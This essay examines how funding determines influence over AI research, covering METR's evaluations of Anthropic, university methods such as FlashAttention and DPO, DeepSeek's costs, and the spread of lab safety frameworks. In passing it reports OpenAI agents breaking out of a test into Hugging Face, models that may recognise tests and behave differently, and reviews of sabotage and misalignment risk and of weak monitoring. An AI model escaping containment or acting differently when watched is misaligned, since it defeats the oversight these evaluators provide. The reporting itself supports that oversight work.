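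Anthropic seems to have done something like that last step. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, relays a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but, instead of releasing it, used it to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge Sonnet's answers. Large models are expensive to run, and Anthropic was then charging five times as much for output from its previous Opus model as for output from Sonnet. A lab that can move most of a large model's abilities into a small one has little reason to sell the large one. Kaplan's statement covers models that Anthropic released, so it may not include any larger model that helped to train them.

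Better algorithms can be expensive to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small runs and become valuable only in large ones. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a design called mixture of experts makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. By the same arithmetic as before, the smaller test would cost about $140 and the larger one about $14 million. A small group could run the cheap test and drop the idea, while a rich lab would have a much better chance of discovering that it works.

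Davidson asks whether AI that improves its own software could set off runaway progress, and he thinks the need to test ideas at large scale changes the answer only slightly. That need matters more for influence, because a researcher without millions of dollars has to persuade someone else to run the decisive test. A rich lab can run far more of these tests, so it has a large say in which ideas the field takes up.

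AI agents may increase this advantage. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026 and had some part in more than 90 per cent of it. Anthropic's analysis covered more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once. A lab that once had to hire more scientists to do more research can now do some of it by buying more compute. McCandlish expects progress could speed up for this reason even if training runs do not get much bigger.

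A lab that has the compute still has to choose what to use it for. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, breaks down the company's own research compute. According to Infobae, 6 per cent went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, which covers alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). If half of the $9.9 billion that Sacra estimates for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in that quarter went on research, 6 per cent would be about $300 million in three months. That is more than twice what Anthropic raised in its first round, and few small organisations could match it. But on these figures, the company spent about 16 times as much on the rest of its research. The 6 per cent figure also relies on Anthropic's own definition of safety and covers a single week, which may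 not be typical.

The recent delay to Anthropic's next model is another example of the split between final runs and research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research has continued while the big run is postponed, and will make up for some of the lost time.

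### What the labs no longer publish

As companies have taken over building large models, they have disclosed less about them. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made that code open source for only four. In 2020, about as many models had open training code as had unreleased code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size, amount of training data and training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Fudan University notes that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, has fallen from 58 to 40.

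Labs keep these details from outside researchers as well as competitors. Without the code and data, an outside researcher can't repeat a training run or check a developer's claim that a particular method made a model safer. Outsiders can only guess at even basic facts, as Nesov's revised estimate shows. They can still test how a model responds to questions and study the inside of open-weight models, though these may differ in important ways from the systems the leading labs are using. Some will choose research questions they can answer with these methods, so secrecy affects the direction of research even among people who take no money from the labs.

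Secrecy also makes the funding studies harder to interpret. Gnewuch and colleagues think companies may be moving away from conferences because they no longer need them to attract attention. OpenAI published its GPT-4 report itself, and Meta released its first Llama paper without waiting for a conference. If so, the share of company-funded papers may have fallen from 11 to 9 per cent between 2020 and 2022 because companies had become more independent of academic research, not because they had lost influence over it.

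OpenAI and Anthropic recently published pretraining figures, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as data that labs usually treat as closely guarded trade secrets. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November 2026 because he wanted labs to agree on shared limits, accepting that competitors would get a clearer picture of where the company stood. Kaplan published Anthropic's twelve days later and called this "responding in kind". OpenAI's disclosure does seem to have prompted Anthropic's, even though publishing put both companies at some disadvantage. Neither company released the methods behind its curve, which other researchers would need to reproduce it.

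A third option is to let an outsider see confidential information without publishing it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unreleased test scores, internal estimates and interviews with its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR about the basis for its conclusions.

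McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. If he is right that they could help other developers, a safety-minded lab that publishes its best methods would gain influence over what other researchers do, but would also speed up the race it says it wants to slow. Keeping the methods secret avoids speeding up the race, and also protects a company that had told investors it might lose to its rivals.

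## What small organisations have changed

METR, the evaluator that saw Anthropic's confidential figures, spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. That is about one six-hundredth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute that year. Nearly half of METR's spending went on salaries, and its best-paid employee earned $244,000. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million more from a group of donors, and METR now lists 25 technical staff on its website. METR is still tiny beside any frontier lab, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls METR's November report on Anthropic the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm about AI.

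### Measuring the tasks AI can finish

METR is best known for its way of measuring AI progress. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years.

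The horizon comes from a curve. If *h* is the horizon, the chance of finishing a task that takes a person time *t* is roughly

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on the curve for a model from late 2025. It had a 50 per cent chance at 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent chance at 27 minutes, which makes *b* about 0.58. On that curve, a task twice as long as the horizon still has a 40 per cent chance of success. The curve is so flat that a model which does ten points better on long tasks can appear to have doubled its horizon. METR's set contained few long tasks, so a handful of results could move the estimate by hours, and METR put the upper limit for this model at over 20 hours.

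A seven-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3 times a year. METR had suspected since its first report that progress sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported this. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that an update with more long tasks confirmed the faster trend. It puts growth at tenfold a year, which would be a doubling about every three and a half months.

METR's fundraising page, *Why donate?*, describes this research as "central to forecasts" of when AI will transform the world. The description is fair, since the AI Futures Project based one of the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, its widely read scenario, on extending METR's trend. A frontier lab has adopted the work of another small research group, Epoch AI. Anthropic tracks its own progress with a version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,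 and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled relies heavily on that version. Anthropic kept Epoch's name for the index.

Neither measure needed a lab's permission, because anyone can test a model that is on sale. METR gets free use of models from the companies it evaluates. It could probably pay for much of its testing itself, but runs that last for days are expensive.

### Reviews that need permission

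METR also reviews the labs' own arguments that their models are safe, which requires documents that only the labs have. In March 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted copy. Anthropic had by then sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the public report to change to match. It expected a similar revision after reviewing another Anthropic report in May. A non-profit with a few dozen staff was therefore getting a frontier lab to revise its risk reports, although revising a report is a much smaller concession than delaying a model.

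METR's dependence on Anthropic is clearer in the October 2026 review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, though mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Unpublished examples, which they could not have seen without access, also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

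METR's terms were already improving. Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team would work as embedded evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools. They may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only limited material, such as customer data and some details of model design.

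The November assessment did not have those terms, because it began earlier. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it and held about 15 interviews. They sent Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose any cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. In a companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic let that judgement stand a few weeks before its stock-market listing, which is some evidence that it does not use its power over METR to suppress bad news. But Mother Jones quotes one sceptic who thought the published version was "missing too much" to settle how fast AI is speeding up its own development.

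The labs can also affect METR without interfering with its reports. Anthropic offered a job to someone co-writing the November assessment, who declined it. METR would now require anyone in that position to step aside. Mother Jones reports that in May METR admitted that some of its staff have close personal connections with people at the labs. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that fundraising partly limits its recruiting, given what the labs pay. The labs' capital therefore makes a small organisation less effective by raising the salaries it must offer. When she wrote this, Barnes was willing to accept donations from individual lab employees, within limits, but METR has since ruled them out.

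Better access would not solve everything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the labs is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about loss of control that an outsider could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. An auditor therefore has to rely on judgement, which the public must take on trust. If Cotra is right, METR's most useful contribution may be to develop those methods, which is slow work but needs the labs' consent less often than auditing does.

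METR depends less on any one company as more take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all joined the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them. If a lab later withdraws, it will at least have to do so publicly.

### University methods that labs took up

In May 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published *FlashAttention*, which made training faster without changing the result. Language models rely on attention, a step that scores every word in a passage against every other, so a passage of 10,000 words needs 100 million scores. Existing programs wrote the whole table of scores to the chip's large, slow memory and read it back. *FlashAttention* worked through the table in blocks small enough to stay in the chip's fast memory. In one test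 it did 13 per cent more arithmetic, but it moved 4.4 gigabytes through the slow memory instead of 40.3 and ran nearly six times as fast.

Meta credited FlashAttention, along with an earlier paper from Google, as the inspiration for the attention code behind its first Llama model. Meta's PyTorch library added FlashAttention in March 2023, so nearly everyone training a model could use it without having heard of its inventors. The Google paper had already addressed attention's memory use, so other people would probably have developed something similar within a year or two. Even a few months' head start on such a widely useful saving is a lot of influence for a university team.

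Another Stanford group simplified the way that developers teach models to give answers people like. The usual method had two stages. Developers trained one model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well with that predictor. Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), showed that a model can learn from the comparisons directly. Let *a* be the number of times likelier the model has become, since training began, to give the preferred answer, and let *b* be the same number for the rejected one. The method treats

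*a*^β / (*a*^β + *b*^β)

as the chance that a person prefers the first answer, and adjusts the model to raise it. The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. If β is 1, and the model has become twice as likely to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the other, the chance is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80 per cent. Developers no longer need the predictor or the reinforcement learning.

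The Stanford group tested direct preference optimisation on models with up to 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A year later Meta used it on Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion. Meta said it had also tried the standard reinforcement learning method, but found that direct preference optimisation needed less compute on large models and performed better. In December 2024 OpenAI began letting customers use the method to adapt OpenAI's models.

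These two methods are the best evidence that a small team can change what rich labs do. The influence can be traced in both cases because the adopters named the source. Both methods also saved the adopters money, so the inventors did not have to persuade anyone to make a sacrifice. They also didn't have to pay for the large-scale test. But such successes are rare. NeurIPS, the conference that accepted direct preference optimisation in 2023, accepted more than 3,200 papers that year, and frontier labs took up very few of them.

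### Public data and open models

The Stanford group tested direct preference optimisation partly on two models from EleutherAI, which began in July 2020 as a volunteer group on the chat service Discord. It had no paid staff and relied on other people's computers. Google's programme of free computing for researchers supplied the chips for GPT-J, EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter model of 2021. CoreWeave, a cloud company, supplied chips for a larger model, and Stability AI, a start-up, supplied them for the Pythia series of 2023. EleutherAI became a non-profit in 2023, funded by companies and individuals.

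EleutherAI, a group with almost no money, probably had more influence through its data than through its models. In December 2020 it published the Pile, 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. Microsoft and Nvidia drew on it for most of the training data of a 530-billion-parameter model, one of the largest of its time. Meta used the Pile's collection of books to help train its first Llama model. That collection contained pirated copies, and authors later sued Meta.

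The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has had far more money. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014 and in 2018 promised it another $125 million over three years. In February 2018 its researchers, with colleagues at the University of Washington, published ELMo, a system that represents a word differently depending on the sentence around it, so "bank" gets one representation beside "river" and another beside "loan". Google's BERT appeared eight months later and soon replaced ELMo almost everywhere. The BERT paper cites ELMo and explains how BERT's approach differs.

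Ai2 now concentrates on openness. Its OLMo models, first released in February 2024, come with their training data, code and intermediate versions so that outsiders can repeat the work. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia gave it $152 million to continue. Ai2 has spent many times more than EleutherAI to set an example. Researchers value its models, but frontier labs have mostly become less open, presumably because publishing their data and code would harm their interests.

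### DeepSeek's bill

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million, which many people took as proof that a small company could match the frontier labs. The figure is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report states that it covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which DeepSeek did not rent.

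If V3's final run used 9.6 per cent of DeepSeek's research compute, the same share as at OpenAI, that research compute would have cost about $58 million. Even that may be low. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Amodei argued at the time that its total spending was not vastly different from that of US labs. He was a competitor who wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, but the hardware estimate partly supports his claim. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, is also incomplete, since it covers only the additional training done on top of V3.

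Much of DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also ran. High-Flyer used machine learning to trade, and had reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export in October 2022. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but that the chip embargo was. DeepSeek had fewer than 200 staff and no outside investors. Few small organisations are in a similar position, and DeepSeek may not be for much longer, since it has been seeking to raise billions of dollars.

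DeepSeek published a training method called group relative policy optimisation in February 2024, and Alibaba and the French lab Mistral have both described using it or a variant of it. When a model learns by trial and error, the developer must judge whether each answer was better or worse than expected. The usual approach trains a second large model to estimate what to expect. DeepSeek's method instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the group, which saves a lot of memory. An answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, a single right answer out of four scores +1.73, while two right answers out of four score +1 each, so rare successes have more effect on training.

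DeepSeek also seems to have affected OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI had released its own reasoning model, o1, four months before R1, but it hid o1's reasoning from users, while anyone could download R1 and read its reasoning. Eleven days after R1 appeared, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models, the first time it had done so since GPT-2 in 2019. Meta had been putting similar pressure on OpenAI with its Llama models for two years, so DeepSeek probably hastened the change rather than caused it.

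### Chinese models in American products

American companies have since adopted Chinese open-weight models widely. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that both start-ups and large firms were using the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later could take years. They want to bar the models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

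Small labs deserve only part of the credit for this. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, which comes from Alibaba, one of China's richest companies. Free weights matter more to a customer choosing a model than the size of the lab does.

Adoption of this kind puts pressure on American labs' prices and gives Congress a reason to act, though it may act against the lab whose model is being adopted. A frontier lab that sells access to its model keeps leverage over customers because it can change the rules or withdraw the model whenever it likes. DeepSeek gives up that leverage when it publishes weights, because it can't control what people do with them, and users can strip out its safeguards.

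### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with less money

The closest comparison for an OpenAI that stayed small is OpenAI before it took on investors. It received roughly $135 million in donations over the non-profit's life, so it had at most about that much before 2019. DeepMind lost about $570 million in 2018, over four times OpenAI's total donations. Anthropic had announced $124 million in funding by 2021, about $700 million by the end of 2022 and roughly $1.5 billion by the summer of 2023. Amazon added $1.25 billion that September.

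| Date | Lab | Work | What others did with it | Lab's funding by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | OpenAI | Gym, a standard set of test problems for reinforcement learning | Researchers everywhere compared their methods on it | At most about $135 million |
| June 2017 | OpenAI, with DeepMind | Training from people's comparisons of a model's behaviour | It led to the method behind ChatGPT | At most about $135 million |
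| July 2017 | OpenAI | Proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method | It became the usual way to train models on such comparisons | At most about $135 million |
| June 2018 | OpenAI | GPT-1, the first of the GPT models | Google compared BERT directly with it | At most about $135 million |
| December 2021 | Anthropic | A framework for working out what small transformers compute | It shaped later research on the inner workings of models | $124 million |
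| April 2022 | Anthropic | A helpful and harmless assistant, with the human comparisons used to train it | The Stanford group tested direct preference optimisation on the data | $124 million |
| December 2022 | Anthropic | Constitutional AI | DeepSeek reported using the approach for V3 | About $700 million |
| October 2023 | Anthropic | Separating a small model's activity into readable features | OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied the technique to larger models | About $2.8 billion |

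OpenAI trained GPT-1 in a month on only eight chips, which would cost less than $20,000 at a few dollars per chip-hour. In 2018 it used much more compute, 256 graphics chips and 128,000 processor cores, for a system that played the video game Dota 2. That system beat professional players the next year, but far less of today's AI descends from it than from GPT-1.

Hindsight makes the list look more impressive, though. People remember GPT-1 because OpenAI later had the money to build GPT-3, and they remember training from human comparisons because it made ChatGPT pleasant to use. If OpenAI had stayed small, Google might have scaled up both ideas, or they might have remained interesting papers for some years. The table also leaves out OpenAI's failures from the same period, such as Universe, a platform for training agents on ordinary computer programs, which OpenAI launched in late 2016 and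 soon abandoned.

Two papers from 2023 offer a better comparison. Three weeks before Anthropic's October paper, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, most of whom worked with EleutherAI, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. It applied essentially the same technique to EleutherAI's Pythia models. Both groups were following up Anthropic's earlier research on why the activity inside a model is so hard to read, so the field would have had the basic idea even without the October paper. Anthropic used its money for the next step. In May 2024 it extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose internals outsiders could not access. Hoagy Cunningham, the smaller group's lead author, had joined Anthropic by then and co-wrote the paper on that work.

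Constitutional AI depended more on capital. Anthropic developed it on models with up to 52 billion parameters, far larger than most university groups could train. Even so, the company's funding at the time was less than 1 per cent of what it has raised since. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy came later, when it already had about $1.5 billion.

The evidence suggests that about $100 million to $150 million was once enough for a lab with exceptional people to produce ideas that the whole field uses. But the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI helped it recruit those people, even though most of the money never arrived, and several of Anthropic's founders had gained their experience using OpenAI's compute. Today, $100 million to $150 million would buy less. It might pay for about 300 researchers for a year at Anthropic's entry-level rate, with nothing left for chips.

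### Labs that gave up

Some other labs had more money than early OpenAI but did not last. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI in 2022 and raised about $1.5 billion, mostly in a single round in 2023. In early March 2024, Inflection announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40 per cent of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his roughly 70 staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. The remaining company turned to selling AI services to businesses.

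Adept, whose founders included two of the transformer's inventors, raised about $415 million to build AI that operates software for users. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant focusing heavily on raising money for its models. Two months later Google rehired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI and licensed its technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope in language models, moved away from competing on them that year.

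Some people at these companies did well. Suleyman now leads Microsoft's development of its own AI models, where he may have more influence than he had at Inflection. But the companies failed as independent labs, and an account that looked only at DeepSeek would miss them. They all tried to build competitive general models, where a rival with ten times the money has the greatest advantage. EleutherAI and the Stanford groups survived falling behind OpenAI because they never had to win customers from it.

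### Where small organisations have had less effect

Rich labs took up FlashAttention, direct preference optimisation and the Pile because these saved them money or work. They could accept METR's time horizon without giving anything up. Small organisations have had much less success in getting labs to make concessions. Ai2 has not persuaded them to publish their data, and METR has no right of access that a lab could not withdraw.

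The clearest attempt came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, who launched xAI that July, but no leading lab announced a pause. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of several rival labs supported him, and Anthropic later delayed its next model.

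The difference may be that Amodei ran a frontier lab, so he had AI development of his own to slow down and rivals who could do the same. But the warnings had also become much easier to believe, because by then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and AI was doing a large part of the labs' research. Amodei might have been taken less seriously in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute might have had a better hearing in 2026 than it got that year.

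## Do rival labs copy a well-funded lab's safety practices?

Small organisations have rarely persuaded a rich lab to give something up. A rich competitor might do better, since labs watch non-profits less closely than companies that compete with them for customers and recruits. Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy depends on this kind of influence between competitors. In five episodes between 2022 and 2026, Anthropic held something back or took on an obligation, and its rivals had a chance to do the same.

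### The chatbot that Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for months to do safety research when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced a chatbot called Bard the following February, and Microsoft added one to its Bing search engine a day later. These companies could not have been following Anthropic's example, because Anthropic did not publicly describe its decision to hold Claude back until March 2023, the month it released Claude.

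Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot in autumn 2022, and that its leaders then gave staff a few weeks to launch one. If that is right, the chatbot that Anthropic held back led OpenAI to launch its own sooner, though probably not by much, since OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and already planned to release it.

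OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, roughly as long as Anthropic says it delayed Claude. Nothing suggests that either lab got the idea from the other. More capital would not have made Anthropic's delay more influential, because rivals didn't know about it.

### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards it must have for models with dangerous abilities. Anthropic became the first company to publish one in September 2023, with its responsible scaling policy. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the levels biologists use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models of the time at ASL-2. A model that could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon would belong at ASL-3, and Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and misuse before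 releasing it.

The idea came from METR, a small organisation then called ARC Evals, which had been working out what such a policy should contain. Anthropic credited it with originating the approach that inspired Anthropic's own policy. METR had no models to apply a policy to, and Anthropic's contribution was to show that a company selling a frontier model would accept one.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic published its safety policy, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. Both work much like Anthropic's, requiring safeguards when tests find a dangerous ability. It is hard to show that the two companies were following Anthropic, because the British government was pushing them in the same direction. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and "responsible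 capability scaling" was first on its list of good practices.

Governments pushed harder at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese lab now called Z.ai, promised to publish frameworks before a third summit in Paris the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris meeting, and xAI published a draft the same month. Meta and xAI look like Cedar and Elm in the invented example, which changed their testing when a law took effect. Anthropic deserves credit for their frameworks only if METR's proposal alone would not have led governments to ask for them.

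A lab gives up almost nothing by publishing a safety framework, so a better sign of influence is whether a rival has given anything up because of one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, after tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Two months later OpenAI applied comparable safeguards to its ChatGPT agent under its own framework. These safeguards use compute and sometimes block harmless requests. OpenAI had been warning since early 2025 that its models were nearing the threshold, so it was probably reacting to its own test results rather than to Anthropic's release. But OpenAI's framework set that threshold, and if Anthropic's example is part of the reason the framework exists, Anthropic can claim some credit for the safeguards.

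There is no way to know whether OpenAI would have paid attention to Anthropic's policy if Anthropic had raised $150 million instead of $1.5 billion. The British government might have, because it had its own reasons for wanting such policies and METR was available to explain them.

### How the frameworks loosened

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it had a model at ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 without defining ASL-4 as promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic later pointed out that it had set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise also covered tests for detecting when a model was getting close to them. Anthropic left the policy change out of its main list of revisions and discussed it only in a marked-up document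 linked from that page.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the adjustment. Anthropic had added a similar exception to its policy six months earlier. OpenAI may have thought of the clause independently, but if labs copy one another's good practices, they can copy weaker ones too.

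In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Quartz reports that the company blamed a regulatory climate that now emphasised national competitiveness over precaution. Kaplan told TIME that stopping would help nobody while competitors pressed ahead. The revised policy still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

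Kaplan's explanation raises doubts about the race to the top. Anthropic had hoped its policy would lead rivals to accept similar limits, but after two and a half years it judged that they had not accepted them firmly enough for Anthropic to keep its own. The frameworks did spread, and most leading labs have now committed to testing for the same few dangers. But Anthropic dropped the most demanding promise, which it had been the first to make.

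### Claude Mythos

By February 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that it decided was too good at hacking to release. In April it announced the model and gave access to about 50 organisations, mostly companies and groups responsible for important software, so that they could repair flaws before criminals found them. It kept Mythos from the public until June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a later post in which Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding it.

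OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from ordinary customers. In February it had begun relaxing some restrictions for security professionals whose identity it had checked, and a week after the Mythos announcement it gave them a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Later in April, within a month of the announcement, it released GPT-5.5 to its ordinary customers, relying on safeguards that block or flag dangerous requests. The UK AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos on hacking tasks.

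OpenAI came closest to Anthropic's restraint in August, when it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Altman stressed that OpenAI still meant to make Astra generally available, because he thought keeping powerful models to "a chosen few" was a poor strategy. He didn't name Anthropic, but the description fits the Mythos release well.

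OpenAI's pause restricted its own staff, unlike Anthropic's restriction on Mythos, which kept customers out while Anthropic's researchers continued to use the model. A lab can use a model it withholds from the public to build the next one, and *Beware delaying public deployment*, by AI Futures Notes, warns against delaying release without also delaying development and internal use.

OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to pause Astra, so the Mythos example explains little of that decision. OpenAI's framework required stronger controls on a model that might have reached its "critical" level of hacking ability. In July, two other OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, saying OpenAI should have paused Astra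 sooner after the break-in.

A small lab could not have set this example, since it would have had no such model to withhold. Capital gave Anthropic the opportunity, but its main rival saw the example and publicly favored a different approach.

### A promise copied within a day

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his essay proposing to pace the frontier. He asked governments and other companies to cooperate, and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* lists desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff among the things he promised the evaluators. Altman agreed the same day that OpenAI would have "independent evaluators with employee-like access".

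Altman used Amodei's phrase and credited him by name, which shows where he got the idea. He probably would not have answered a small lab so quickly. The other replies contained no commitments. Hassabis thought the direction correct but wanted to work through the details. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. According to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, Alexandr Wang of Meta posted, without giving figures, that his division was rapidly increasing the share of its work that goes into alignment, which he thought might come to limit how fast it could scale up its models.

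Much of what Amodei proposed in his essay was already under discussion. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes a July open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Daily Brief lists reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Ten days before the essay, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that some of its senior leaders had signed, and that it would soon explain how it meant to contribute. The day before the essay, Altman said that OpenAI was considering a slowdown, preferably with the rest of the industry.

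The labs had also been giving evaluators access. For a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit became three visits totalling six days. The evaluators noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

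That investigation suggests why evaluators wanted more than visits. They had usually examined finished models shortly before release, but the Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many dangers depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. An evaluator needs to be inside the company to see most of this.

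### What the evaluators received

Anthropic and OpenAI both hesitated to put evaluators' editorial independence into contracts. Amodei had written that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for the report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic disputed that the account described all its discussions.

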